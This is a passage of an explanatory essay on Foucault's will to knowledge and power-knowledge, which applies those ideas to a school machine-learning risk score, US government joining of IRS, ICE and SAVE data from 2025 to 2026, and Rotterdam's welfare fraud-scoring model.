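# Foucault's will to knowledge, machine learning and government by algorithm

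## What Foucault meant by the will to knowledge

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was a French philosopher and historian who wrote about asylums, clinics, prisons and sexuality, and about the bodies of knowledge that grew up around them. "The will to knowledge" (*la volonté de savoir*, also translated as "the will to know") is his name for the historical forces and procedures that drive a society to produce knowledge. He contrasted it with the older idea that people gather knowledge because they are born wanting it. The phrase was the title of his first lecture course at the Collège de France, the Paris institution where he taught from 1970 until his death, and of the first volume of his *History of Sexuality* (1976).

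Within two years of that first course, Foucault had reached the claim for which he is now best known, that procedures of power create fields of knowledge, and that this knowledge in turn extends the power. Later writers have applied the claim to databases, risk scores and machine learning. Critics of capitalism have long described how owners accumulate capital, and knowledge also accumulates when people give it up and others store and use it. The later writers' work therefore raises the question of whether the accumulation of knowledge needs its own critique or whether the critique of capital already covers it. The answer depends a good deal on what Foucault claimed, and he began with a sentence from Aristotle.

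### Aristotle and the natural desire to know

Aristotle opens his *Metaphysics* by stating that all human beings by nature desire to know. His evidence is that they enjoy using their senses, especially sight, even when doing so isn't useful. Foucault spent his lecture of 9 December 1970 on these few lines. The editors had no recording of the course, so they based the published text, *Leçons sur la volonté de savoir* (2011), on his manuscript, which gives the argument in compressed form, much of it in numbered points.

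Foucault noticed that Aristotle's evidence does not quite match his claim. Aristotle claims that people desire knowledge, but his evidence is that they enjoy sensation, and desire is for something one lacks, while pleasure is in something one already has. He also appeals to nature, where the senses help animals stay alive, yet he picks out only sensations that serve no purpose. Foucault granted that Aristotle can close these gaps, but only by drawing on the rest of his philosophy. There, sensation counts as knowledge because it grasps real qualities of things, pleasure accompanies any activity that goes as it should, and sight pleases most because it shows us the most differences. The small pleasure of idle looking is then a foretaste of contemplation, the knowledge pursued only for its own sake that Aristotle places at the top of human life.

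By this point the desire to know has no separate role. Knowledge comes before it, in the senses, and is also its goal, so desire is only knowledge that has not arrived yet. Truth links the two because the senses already reach it. Wanting and knowing therefore have the same object, and the person who wants to know is the same person who will eventually know. If knowing is natural, nobody has to ask what drives it. Behrent (2012), in *The Genealogy of Genealogy*, a long review of the course, says that in this tradition the word "will" adds nothing to the word "knowledge".

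Foucault listed what Aristotle had to exclude to reach this view. One was the knowledge found in Greek tragedy, which the gods hoard and which blinds or kills the hero it concerns. Oedipus is not drawn to the truth about himself by a natural inclination. Another was Plato's theory that learning is remembering, although Foucault thought Plato had solved the same problem in a different way, since a soul that once knew everything also has knowledge before it has the desire to know. The third, and the most important for what follows, was the challenge from the Sophists, the paid teachers of argument in ancient Greece. They raised the possibility that people learn for bad reasons, such as winning unjust lawsuits. They also raised the question of why knowledge, if people desire it, should not be bought and sold like any other good.

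Is this fair to Aristotle? Only partly, I would think any reader of the *Metaphysics* might reply.

Nothing in Foucault's lecture refutes the idea that people are born curious, and a toddler emptying a cupboard is evidence that they are. But inborn curiosity is presumably much the same in every century, so it cannot explain why one society keeps registers of sins and another keeps registers of school marks. It also doesn't explain why sixteen-year-olds sit exams, writing down answers that the examiner already knows.

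### Nietzsche's alternative

Foucault took his other model from Friedrich Nietzsche. *Five Modalities of Michel Foucault's Use of Nietzsche's Writings (1959–73)* (Harcourt, 2021) quotes a letter of July 1967 in which Foucault wrote that he was beginning to see why Nietzsche had always fascinated him. He had found in Nietzsche a "morphology" (a study of the forms) of the will to knowledge in European civilisation, which readers had neglected in favour of the will to power.

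Foucault's account of the will to knowledge starts with the claim that people invented knowledge. In *Lecture on Nietzsche*, given at McGill University in April 1971, Foucault (2013) began from Nietzsche's 1873 fable in which clever animals in a lost corner of the universe "invented knowledge". He took "invented" to mean that knowledge arose at some point, under particular circumstances, and might never have arisen, whereas "origin" would suggest that it was always going to unfold.

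The sources of knowledge lie outside it. *Histoire des systèmes de pensée*, Foucault's summary of the course for the Collège's yearbook, describes how Nietzsche found instincts, impulses, fear and the wish to appropriate behind knowledge, all fighting one another. Knowledge comes out of that fight as a shaky truce that every party is ready to break. It is therefore an event, or a series of events, rather than the permanent human faculty Aristotle had seen, and it always serves some interest other than its own.

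In the McGill lecture, quoted by Harcourt, Foucault said, "Knowledge was invented, but truth was invented later still." Nietzsche held that living creatures got by on useful errors for a very long time, and that people only later began sorting statements into true and false, a practice that itself rested on a falsification.

Foucault himself raised the difficulty, under Kant's name, of how anyone can know what lies outside knowledge. A true statement about the sources of knowledge must be made from inside knowledge, and nothing guarantees the truth of a statement made from outside it. Foucault thought Nietzsche escaped this problem only by separating knowledge from truth, so that knowing is no longer by definition knowing the truth. This is a large concession, and it makes Foucault vulnerable to the charge of relativism.

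He did not, however, ask his audience to swallow Nietzsche whole. In the last lecture of the course, on 17 March 1971, which *Lectures on the Will to Know* gives in English, he described the task as testing whether the model was usable, and he drew four principles from it:

- Exteriority: something altogether different from knowledge lies behind it.
- Fiction: truth is an effect of fiction and error.
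- Dispersion: truth passes through many events, and no single subject carries it.
- Event: truth happens, and nobody finds it ready-made.

In *James Faubion on the Will to Know*, Faubion reads these as working hypotheses that might fail their test. He also points out that Foucault never adopted the will to power, Nietzsche's own candidate for what lies outside knowledge. Foucault acknowledged to the audience that the project of analysing the will to know "has not been carried out".

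Foucault's test case was Greek justice. In Homer's world, when two men quarrelled, one challenged the other to swear an oath before the gods. People judged mainly whether the challenge had followed the right sequence, rather than what had happened, and left it to the gods to deal with a liar. Over the following centuries, a judge came to stand between the parties, witnesses testified to what they had seen, and cities wrote down their laws. Foucault traced the change to humble causes, including peasant debt, the introduction of coinage and new rites for purifying murderers. Once a killing was believed to pollute the whole city, the city had to find out who had done it. In Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*, a slave living in a hut can settle the matter because he witnessed the events.

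So in this account, the kind of truth Aristotle took for granted, a statement that matches a fact, has a history in the law courts. Behrent draws out a further point, that the new judge's authority depended on looking neutral. Greek thinkers came to insist that truth and power do not mix, which hid the power the courts exercised through their findings. This is a sketch of ancient history, and a classicist could dispute much of it. Its more modest lesson seems sound to me if we accept the Homeric evidence. A society can settle disputes without finding facts, so historians have to explain fact-finding.

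### Savoir and connaissance

Foucault used the two ordinary French words for knowledge, *connaissance* and *savoir*, in different senses. At the end of the first lecture, he used *connaissance* for the arrangement he had just found in Aristotle, where wanting to know and knowing belong together from the start. *Savoir* was what one has to remove from that arrangement in order to see it as something people want, fight over or use to dominate others. A month later, he described *savoir* as the whole set of events in which knowing takes place, and *connaissance*, the relation between a knower and a thing known, as an effect within those events.

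Foucault's account of "discursive practices" in the yearbook summary is more useful for a case study than those definitions, which are better suited to a polemic against Aristotle. He says there that a discursive practice defines a field of objects, the standpoint from which someone may legitimately know them, and the norms for forming concepts. It exists in institutions, techniques and ways of teaching as well as in texts. Read alongside that account, savoir is the organised field that makes certain objects knowable, and connaissance is what a particular knower knows within it.

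A school exam illustrates the difference between connaissance and savoir. A teacher who knows that a pupil called Anna scored 43 out of 100 in mathematics has connaissance. That knowledge depends on savoir, which here includes a syllabus, a marking scheme, a year group to compare Anna with, and the assumption that mathematical ability is a quantity of which a pupil has more or less. The teacher did not invent these things and could not abolish them by changing her mind. Anna can dispute her score by asking for a re-mark, but there is no procedure for disputing the assumption that mathematical ability is a quantity.

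This also makes the word "will" less mysterious. In the first lecture, Foucault worried that talking of a will would bring back a sovereign subject, some great mind that wants to know. He therefore tied the will to know to actual systems of domination, and in the summary he called it "anonymous and polymorphous". The school classifies sixteen-year-olds through its timetable and forms, even if nobody there wants to classify them.

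### The will to truth as a system of exclusion

Foucault gave his inaugural lecture, *L'ordre du discours* ("The Order of Discourse"), a week before the course began. It appeared in French in 1971 and in English, as *The Discourse on Language*, in the 1972 translation of his book *The Archaeology of Knowledge*. In the lecture, he described how societies control what people say and named three systems of exclusion. The first forbids certain words. The second divides reason from madness and discounts what the mad say. The third is the will to truth, the form of the will to knowledge that sorts statements into true and false and excludes the false. Foucault argued that the first two had been drifting towards the third for centuries, growing more fragile as it grew stronger.

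The seminar Foucault ran alongside the course, on psychiatrists' expert opinions in nineteenth-century French criminal trials, gives an example of the drift. Penal law had mostly set out what people must not do. Now psychiatrists also told the court what kind of person the accused was, which they presented as scientific truth, and courts began to rely on such findings as well as on prohibitions.

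In the first lecture, Foucault treated truth as a system of exclusion and asked whether the will to truth is as historical as the other exclusions, whether it relies on a network of institutions as they do, and whether it constrains other practices. He claimed the analogy only in part, and it doesn't imply that truth is whatever the authorities decide. A pupil who writes that seven times eight is 54 is wrong whoever marks the paper, and his argument is consistent with that. History affects who may set the questions, which kinds of answer can count as correct at all, and what happens to the things a pupil knows that the examination doesn't cover. If Anna can strip and rebuild a tractor engine, her skill isn't marked false, but it never appears in the record.

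### Power-knowledge

Progressive Geographies' *Power, Nietzsche and the Greeks*, a review of the course, notes that Foucault applied genealogy first to knowledge, then to truth, and only afterwards to power. A genealogy here is a history of how a practice or belief arose, written to question its apparent necessity. Foucault turned to power in his second course, which ran from November 1971 to March 1972. Ewald and Harcourt (2023), in *Situation du cours*, describe that course as continuing the research on the will to know by studying legal institutions.

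Foucault stated the general thesis in his summary of that course, in *Théories et institutions pénales*. He held that no savoir forms without a system for communicating, recording, accumulating and moving it, and that such a system is itself a form of power, bound up with other forms. Conversely, nobody exercises power without extracting, appropriating, distributing or withholding some savoir. He called the pair "power-knowledge".

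A school exam shows how power and knowledge depend on each other. To produce three hundred comparable marks, a school has to be able to compel attendance, impose silence, put the same questions to everyone at the same hour, and keep the results. It needs those marks to place pupils in sets, award certificates and turn some pupils away. The pupils in the new sets are then examined again the following year.

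Foucault's thesis concerns how knowledge comes to exist, though people often hear it as a restatement of "knowledge is power", the slogan usually credited to Francis Bacon. The slogan covers only the effect of knowledge on power, treating knowledge as an existing tool that strengthens whoever uses it. This is true of Anna's revision, since the more mathematics she knows, the more she can do. Foucault's thesis draws attention instead to the school's knowledge of Anna, where she is the person known and someone else gains power.

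Foucault's thesis differs more subtly from the theory of ideology. In the Marxist version of that theory, the interests of a ruling class distort what people believe, and the critic's job is to expose the distortion. Foucault did not deny that this happens, but wrote that power and knowledge are not linked by interests and ideologies *alone*. If the examination were scrupulously fair, with anonymous scripts, two markers for each and no cultural bias in the questions, a critic of ideology could still attack the school's claims about merit but would have no distortion in the marks to expose. Foucault's thesis would still apply, because accurate marks also rank and divide pupils, perhaps more effectively than inaccurate ones. This part of his argument has the most bearing on machine learning, where much public criticism concerns error and bias, because his criticism would still apply to a model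 that corrected both.

Foucault also kept class in the analysis. In the last lecture of the 1971 course, he set out to show truth as an effect of struggle between social classes. He examined how that struggle determines who may speak, about what, and to what use, and refused only to treat what people say as a reflection of it. This leaves open how his analysis relates to the critique of capital. The terms he chose in 1972, "extraction", "appropriation" and "accumulation", could come from a treatise on political economy.

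The phrase "No savoir" is sweeping, though Foucault called the whole thesis a working hypothesis. If every recording system counts as power, even a notebook, the thesis is safe but uninformative. If power means the capacity to direct what other people do, the thesis is much more informative, but it has obvious exceptions, such as the birdwatcher who keeps a private list. Foucault himself accepted that once scientists use a procedure simply as a method, it is detached from its relation to forms of power. His claim was about how such procedures were formed. It therefore seems safest to read it as a thesis about how fields of knowledge form, and to expect it to hold best where those fields study people.

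He named three of these procedures. Measure, which he tied to the Greek city, served to create order by establishing a just proportion between people and between things, and mathematical and physical knowledge grew from it. Inquiry, which establishes facts by questioning witnesses and collecting records, served to centralise the medieval state, and the empirical sciences grew from it. Examination, which observes, grades and files individuals against a norm, served to select and exclude people in industrial societies, and psychology, psychiatry and sociology grew from it. Confession, in which people tell the truth about themselves to someone who interprets it, became a major theme of his later work.

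### From the examination to the machine-learning model

Foucault died in June 1984, and the lectures deal with oaths, coins, courts and asylums. Others extended his ideas to algorithms, among them the Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns, who coined the term "algorithmic governmentality" for steering behaviour through automated data collection and profiling. Judging whether this extension works requires knowing how a model is made, rather than relying on Foucault's authority.

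In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of using one written by a person. Suppose a school wants to predict in January which pupils will fail mathematics in June. The examples, or training data, are the records of 5,000 former pupils. Each record contains input variables, such as days absent and the mid-year mark, and a target, the outcome the model should predict, which here is whether the pupil failed. The program starts with arbitrary weights on the inputs. It then repeatedly predicts the outcome for every former pupil, measures how far its predictions are from what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Finally, staff test the model on records they kept back, to see whether it works on pupils it was not fitted to.

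A very simple model of this kind might end up as follows:

s = 1 + 0.08 × (days absent) − 0.05 × (mid-year mark)

probability of failing = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The second line only converts the score s into a number between 0 and 1. Anna has a mid-year mark of 50 and ten days of absence, so s is −0.7 and her predicted probability of failing is about 33%. A classmate with the same mark and twenty days of absence gets about 52%. To act on these predictions, the school needs a threshold above which it flags a pupil. It would flag only the classmate at a threshold of 50%, but both pupils at 30%.

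Larger models may have billions of weights, but the sequence is the same. For a language model, the examples are passages of text and the target is the next fragment of each passage. Developers usually add training afterwards, much of it on people's judgements of the model's answers.

The choices of target and threshold both deserve suspicion. The target may differ from what the school wants to know. The model predicts only whether a pupil will fail in June, and a pupil who has learned the mathematics can still fail through illness or panic. Staff choose the threshold themselves rather than deriving it from the data. They may set it at one level to fill ten places in a tuition group, and at another to keep weak candidates out of the exam and protect the school's pass rate, so the same score can get one pupil help and keep another from sitting the exam.

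As in Foucault's examination, the school observes individuals, compares them with a population, divides them at a cut-off and files the result. But Anna knows when she is sitting an examination and can prepare for it, whereas she may never learn that she has a risk score. Her mark depends on her own answers, while the score depends on what happened to other pupils who resembled her in the respects that were recorded. If the software sends a warning letter by itself, a field of knowledge has a consequence though no teacher holds the belief, so there may be no one who knows anything in the old sense. Foucault's savoir fits that situation rather well because it never needed a founding subject, but his examination fits it less well because it has a watching examiner.

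### Four questions for a case

In the 1972 summary, Foucault wrote that in a judicial inquiry a system of power determines what counts as savoir, who extracts it, from whom and how, how it circulates, and at what point it accumulates and leads to a decision. With some adaptation, this list gives four questions to ask about any system that collects and uses knowledge about people, or takes knowledge from them.

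1. **How is the knowledge collected?** The examination relies on compulsory attendance and a fixed set of questions. The risk score relies on registers that the school was keeping anyway, for other reasons.
2. **What new object or kind of person does it define?** The examination gives us the pupil who is "below average", a description that needs an average before it can apply to anyone. The model adds the pupil "at risk", who has not failed anything yet.
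3. **What can be done to people with it, and does doing it yield more records?** The school can move Anna to a lower set or offer her tuition. Either way it will record how she gets on, and if she passes, she enters next year's training data as a pupil with ten absences who did not fail.
4. **Who holds the stock, and who can contest it?** Foucault's list has nothing that corresponds to the second half of this question. Anna can ask for a re-mark of her paper. To contest the score she would have to know that it exists, see the weights, and find someone with the authority to change the threshold. The first half is where the critique of capital comes in. If a company holds the records and sells predictions from them, that critique has terms ready for the situation, such as ownership, labour and price. If a state school holds them and sells nothing, those terms are harder to apply, although the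 records pile up just the same.

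## Joined government databases in the United States

In 2025 the United States government began joining records that separate agencies had collected for separate purposes, so that immigration officers could use tax files and election officials could check voters against data from Social Security, the federal pension system. Foucault's account of how states came to hold such records begins at a time when courts did not try to find out what had happened.

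### From the ordeal to the inquiry

Foucault's example of the Homeric oath comes from a chariot race in the *Iliad*, after which Menelaus accuses Antilochus of a foul. The organisers had posted a man at the turn to watch, but nobody questions him. Menelaus dares Antilochus to swear by Zeus that he did not cheat, and Antilochus backs down. Foucault called this procedure the "test" and retold the episode twice in the lectures that Harcourt (2023) brought together in *Readings for EHESS Graduate Seminar*.

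In Rio de Janeiro in 1973, Foucault described another example of the test, from the Germanic law of the early Middle Ages. That law treated a killing as a quarrel between two families, and its procedure regulated their fight. A man accused of murder might clear himself by bringing twelve relatives to swear for him. They did not need to have seen anything, since their oaths showed only that he had supporters. He might instead undergo an ordeal, such as being thrown into water with his limbs tied, or fight his accuser, and whoever won was in the right.

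On Foucault's account, the growth of the state ended this. Justice moved a great deal of wealth through fines and confiscations, and rulers increasingly took control of justice. A crime became an offence against the ruler's order as well as an injury to the victim, so the ruler's officials could prosecute without waiting for a complaint. Because they could hardly fight a duel with every suspect, they used administrative methods instead.

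Charlemagne's officials had sometimes settled questions about land or taxes by summoning local notables and making them swear to tell what they knew. The church had a fuller procedure. A bishop touring his diocese asked in each place what had gone wrong since the last visit, and if he heard of an offence, he asked who had done it. Royal courts took up the same questions, asking who did what, whether it was common knowledge, who saw it, what the evidence was, and whether the suspect confessed. The method also suited taxation. William the Conqueror's Domesday survey of 1086, another of Foucault's examples, established who held which land in England and what it was worth.

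*Peasant Revolts, Germanic Law and the Medieval Inquiry*, a Progressive Geographies review of Foucault's 1971–72 course, highlights his phrase for this, a "power of information". Foucault traced the empirical sciences back to this method and pointed out that Francis Bacon, who gave it a theory, was an administrator. He therefore remarked that we belong to an "inquisitorial civilisation", one that has spent centuries extracting, moving and accumulating knowledge. The Inquisition that hunted heretics was one version of this system, and scientists who later contrasted their calm inquiries with its tyranny had forgotten that the two were related.

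The claim that botany inherited its methods from bishops' inquiries is the weakest part of the story. A naturalist could learn to observe and take notes without canon law, and Bacon's career suggests a link but doesn't prove one. It is far easier to believe that government records descend from earlier inquiries, because a tax survey and a tax file do the same job.

### The era of the report

Medieval kings occasionally gathered information by questioning villagers under oath, which was slow. In the last lecture of his next course, on 28 March 1973, Foucault described how the state came to gather information continuously. He said that around the time of the French Revolution and Napoleon's Consulate, the state began to require every official who exercised power to produce knowledge as well. A prefect, prosecutor or policeman had to carry out his orders and then report what they had achieved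 and what needed correcting.

Foucault compared French documents from three periods to show how officials' reports became statistics. Sartine, who ran the Paris police before the Revolution, sent his minister scattered items about individuals. Fouché, Napoleon's police minister, sent syntheses on the state of crime and political opposition. From the 1820s the ministry of justice published annual tables, in which the same kind of information had passed through what Foucault called a "knowledge machine" of abstraction and counting.

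In a note in the margin of his manuscript, included in Harcourt's collection, Foucault wrote that "we enter the era of the report" and ranked the report with feedback in modern technology and double-entry bookkeeping in the economy. Both make correction possible. A thermostat measures the effect of its heating and adjusts it, and a bookkeeper who enters each transaction twice can see from the totals when something is wrong. The report likewise lets a government learn what its action did and act again. In another note, Foucault complained that philosophers had criticised abstraction a thousand times but nobody had written the history of "the administrative extraction of knowledge".

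Tax was part of that history from the start. Foucault's list of what administrators learned includes who could pay taxes and whom they had to watch to make sure they paid. The people in the files did not necessarily see the results. *Arcana Mathematica Imperii* (Pasquinelli, 2017) quotes a 1978 lecture in which Foucault recalled that governments long treated statistics as secrets of power.

### The order to join the files

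On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos", with the stated aim of stopping waste, fraud and abuse. It directed the heads of federal agencies to give designated officials full and prompt access to unclassified records, remove internal rules that impeded sharing, and seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order could not repeal statutes and applied only as far as the law allowed, so the disputes that followed were mostly about what existing statutes prohibited.

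Joining files also requires software. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, gave the data-analysis company Palantir about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system for selecting people to arrest and following each case through to departure. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described a second Palantir tool, ELITE, which maps possible targets, opens a file on each, and scores how likely it is that an address is current. The critique of capital applies to the contracts, since a firm profits from deportation, but less well to the records. Palantir says its customers control their own data, and ICE wants an address to find someone, not to sell it.

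### A taxpayer's address

Suppose a roofer in Houston has no Social Security number. He still owes tax, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, issues him a taxpayer identification number. The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing* notes that holders of these numbers are usually noncitizens. Each spring the roofer puts the number on a return, with his name and home address, so that the IRS can credit his payments and write to him.

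Section 6103 of the tax code keeps tax returns confidential. Congress wrote this protection after the Watergate scandal, in which the White House had used tax information to harass its enemies. A brief by 115 members of Congress, published by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026), argues that the section is also meant to encourage people to comply with the tax laws voluntarily.

One of the exceptions covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. For these, the statute protects most of what a taxpayer reports more strictly than his "identity", which it defines to include his name and mailing address. The government therefore argues, Thomson Reuters reports, that the IRS must hand over an address whenever it receives a valid request, without a court order.

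A valid request must already contain the taxpayer's name and address, so an agency can check or update what it knows about a person but cannot use the tax files as a directory.

The IRS and the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, signed an agreement to share data in April 2025. Several IRS officials quit over the agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). ICE then asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and the IRS returned 47,289 matches, a little under 4%.

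The IRS's method of producing those matches decided the case. Its computers checked whether ICE had put five or nine digits in the address field, the length of an American postcode. The digits did not have to form a real postcode, and ICE did not have to name a street, city or state. Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* quotes the judges' finding that ICE mostly failed to meet the legal conditions and used names and taxpayer numbers instead. Thomson Reuters reports that the trial judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, said ICE could have given the address as "Don't Care 12345" and still received the real one.

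The IRS and the appeals court counted the errors differently. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* reports an IRS official's estimate that the agency had wrongly added address details in under 5% of the matches, which would be fewer than 2,400 people. If so, ICE mostly got confirmation of addresses it already had. The appeals court objected to all 47,289 matches because the IRS had never confirmed for any of them that ICE's request plausibly contained the taxpayer's address. Both could be right, since most of the answers may have been harmless under the statute, but the IRS had no way of knowing which.

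The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, has ruled on the exchange twice, with different results. On 24 February 2026 it declined to block the agreement, holding that the statute clearly authorises the IRS to disclose an address on a valid request, as Yale Journal on Regulation's *D. C. Circuit Review* explains. On 8 September a different panel upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order halting the disclosures, because the procedure did not ensure that the requests were valid. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the court's warning that officials who wilfully break section 6103 face "steep civil and criminal consequences". A judge in Massachusetts has separately blocked the sharing, and the government has appealed. The latest of these rulings keeps the exchange halted, but the IRS has already sent the 47,289 answers.

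### Checking the citizenship of voters

The other large join, SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), had the opposite outcome in court. Congress created SAVE in 1986, and for most of its history agencies used it to check the status of immigrants applying for benefits. Staff generally needed an immigration number to look someone up, so a person born in the United States had no entry. In 2025 the Trump administration connected SAVE to Social Security data, and states could then search it in bulk by Social Security number. Joffe-Block (2026), in *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*, describes the result as a tool to check the citizenship of all Americans.

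By May 2026 states had run at least 67 million voter registrations through SAVE, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and it had flagged tens of thousands as possible noncitizens or dead people. Texas ran its entire list of more than 18 million voters, and SAVE flagged 2,724 of them, about 0.015%, as "potential noncitizens". Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) describes one of them, Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and had become an American citizen as a teenager, more than ten years earlier. His county gave him 30 days to send proof of citizenship or lose his registration.

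It is hard to say how often this happens. Homeland Security lowered its accuracy target for SAVE from 99% to 97%, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that measured accuracy fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. That measure comes from records that staff checked by hand, and it cannot be the rate at which bulk searches wrongly flag citizens. If it were, Texas would have had about 360,000 false flags. Voters need to know how many of the flagged people are citizens, and the evidence for that comes from individual counties. *What Is the SAVE System?*, from the voting-rights group Campaign Legal Center, reports that more than half of the people flagged in one Texas county were citizens. In Duval County, all three flagged voters were citizens.

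The Texas Tribune found errors affecting at least 87 voters across 29 counties, and county officials suspected there were more. If all 87 were on the Texas list, the errors affected at least about 3% of it. Records requested by The Texas Tribune (2026) show that Jane Nelson, the state's chief election officer, who had sent out the list, also raised questions about the data with Homeland Security. Even so, the searches have not supported the president's claim that many noncitizens vote.

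On 22 June 2026 a federal judge in Washington, Sparkle Sooknanan, ruled the enlarged system unlawful. She held that Congress had expressly prohibited the government from centralising Americans' identifying information, and that the agencies knew it. *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (Swenson and Hussein, 2026) quotes a post in which the department's general counsel replied that the left was fighting to stop the government from "solving problems they insist do not exist".

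The government asked to keep using SAVE during its appeal. The D.C. Circuit refused on 4 September in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), with one judge dissenting, largely because the government had raised its main arguments only after losing. The Supreme Court allowed it three weeks later, as NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports. States could therefore use SAVE again before the November elections, although the order did not decide whether SAVE is legal.

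### Koopman on forms and identifiers

Anthony Nel, whom nobody had been watching, most likely ran into trouble because two files disagreed. ProPublica reports that audits have repeatedly found Social Security's citizenship data out of date, especially for people who naturalised. A clerk records a person's status when they get a number, and the entry may not be updated if they later become a citizen.

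The American philosopher Colin Koopman's theory suits this case better than most accounts of surveillance. *How We Became Our Data* (2019) covers the decades before 1940, when American officials standardised birth certificates and issued the first Social Security numbers, psychologists turned personality into scores, and appraisers wrote race into the forms they used to value houses. Koopman argues that designing a form is already an exercise of power, because it settles which facts about a person count, and in what units, before anyone has collected them. He calls this power "infopower" and says it works mainly through "formatting". In his account, formats "fasten" people, which means that they tie people to certain categories and also speed up whatever others do with them.

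Both senses fit the two American cases. The Social Security number began as a way to credit earnings to the right worker when many people shared a name. Because nearly everyone now has one and many agencies record it, it also lets a computer match files that nobody designed to be joined. The roofer's taxpayer number does the same, and it also indicates that the holder probably could not get a Social Security number, since most people who have one could not. Section 6103 required ICE to supply a name and an address. In practice a name and a number were enough, so the identifier replaced the prior knowledge of the person that the law had called for.

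The theory also predicts who will suffer from the errors. In December 2025, election officials from several states warned Homeland Security that SAVE might misidentify naturalised citizens, older Americans and married women who had changed their names. These people's lives changed or began in ways the database fields don't capture. Better matching wouldn't remove the problem, because citizenship is a legal status that a person can acquire after their record was last updated.

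Koopman explains the timing less well. The IRS had issued taxpayer numbers for almost thirty years before the 2025 agreement, and Social Security numbers are far older. The formats made the files easy to join, but someone still had to decide to join them, and law and departmental habit had long kept them apart.

### The case for plain privacy law

A lawyer might doubt that Foucault is useful here, since no court has ever issued an injunction on the basis of a genealogy of the inquiry. States have always taxed, deported and kept lists. American statutes already describe what went wrong in these cases, in ordinary words such as purpose, notice and disclosure. Judges used those statutes to stop one system and to halt the other for three months.

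The objection is right about whether the government broke the law, and Foucault's work does not help answer that question. The coercion would not have surprised him, since the course in which he studied the inquiry begins with soldiers and judges crushing a tax revolt in Normandy in 1639.

The February 2026 ruling is a problem for the objection. If ICE fills in every field correctly next time, section 6103 will allow the roofer's address, which he gave in order to pay tax, to go to the officers who want to deport him. Privacy law of this sort regulates how the transfer is made. A critic who still thinks the transfer is wrong has to explain why in other terms, and a defender who disagrees at least has to justify the transfer itself.

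Foucault's history also helps identify a change in SAVE that the litigation mostly does not address. Americans have generally registered to vote by signing a statement, under penalty of perjury, that they are citizens. This is an oath, enforced by a court rather than by Zeus as in Homer, and it settles the matter unless somebody has a reason to doubt it. SAVE checks everyone without such a reason, and if the files conflict with a voter's statement, the voter must produce a document. Officials in the medieval inquiry questioned people first and then made the record, whereas officials using SAVE start with existing records and call on the person as a witness only if the records look wrong.

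Each answer can also give the system new information. When flagged voters send in passports, counties learn which flags were mistaken, and Homeland Security has had to send corrected results to five states. This resembles the work of Foucault's prefect, who reported on the effects of his orders. The IRS exchange is less like his work, because a computer returned results for 47,289 people and no official had to form a view about any of them.

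Foucault's account poorly explains the legal barriers between government databases. It describes a civilisation that extracts, moves and accumulates knowledge, yet Congress passed laws against moving it, and for decades those laws more or less held. His 1972 list of what power does with knowledge helps explain them, because it includes withholding as well as extraction. Section 6103 withholds taxpayers' addresses from the police so that the tax office can go on extracting them. Taxpayers who conclude that their addresses are no longer protected can stop filing, and the government will then lose both their taxes and their addresses.

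## Welfare fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

People on welfare are less free than taxpayers to stop reporting to the state, because they lose their payments if they do. In the Netherlands they have to declare changes in their income and household, keep appointments with a caseworker, and show that they speak Dutch or are trying to learn it. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam put this information, along with caseworkers' opinions of recipients, into a machine-learning model that it used to rank its about 30,000 recipients by their predicted chance of breaking the rules. Amsterdam meanwhile worked on a model that it hoped would be fairer, tried it on real applicants in 2023, and dropped it.

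### The examination and the norm

A welfare score descends more from the examination than from the inquiry. Foucault described the examination in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), his history of the prison. An examination can begin without any event to prompt it. His examples include the school test, the military inspection and the eighteenth-century hospital, where the doctor's occasional visits became regular rounds.

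Kings traditionally displayed their power to crowds, whose members remained anonymous. In an examination, the people under authority are on view one at a time, and the authority can stay out of sight. The examiner also keeps notes in a standard form, so that a clerk can work out averages and compare one person with the next. These notes turn each person into what Foucault called a "case", someone whom an institution can describe and measure, and may then decide to train, correct or exclude. In earlier centuries, having one's life written down was a privilege of the great. Foucault noticed that disciplinary institutions keep fuller records on people with less power, so that a child has a fuller record than an adult, and a patient a fuller one than a healthy person. The same is probably true of welfare recipients compared with their landlords.

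The comparison needs a norm, which can be a minimum, an average or an ideal. A norm gives everyone a position, whereas a law divides what people may do from what they may not and leaves those who obey it alone.

In *Automating the managerial gaze*, Diefenhardt (2025) traces a similar history in hiring, from twentieth-century personnel tests and statistics to HireVue, a company that sells automated assessments of job applicants. Diefenhardt treats these tools as a form of algorithmic governmentality and questions why the debate about them focuses on whether the scores are objective and accurate.

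### Rotterdam's 315 variables

Outsiders know how Rotterdam's model worked because Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years asking for it. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over both the code and the finished model. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds. It instead sent charts of each variable in a web file whose source code turned out to contain the data with names removed.

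The consulting firm Accenture helped build the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. The version in use in 2020 and 2021 had 315 input variables. Many were routine administrative data, such as age, sex, district and the number of days at the current address. About 20 concerned language. Another 54 recorded caseworkers' judgements, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which also ran in WIRED. A caseworker might note that someone's clothes or make-up were wrong for a job application, or assess how well that person could influence others.

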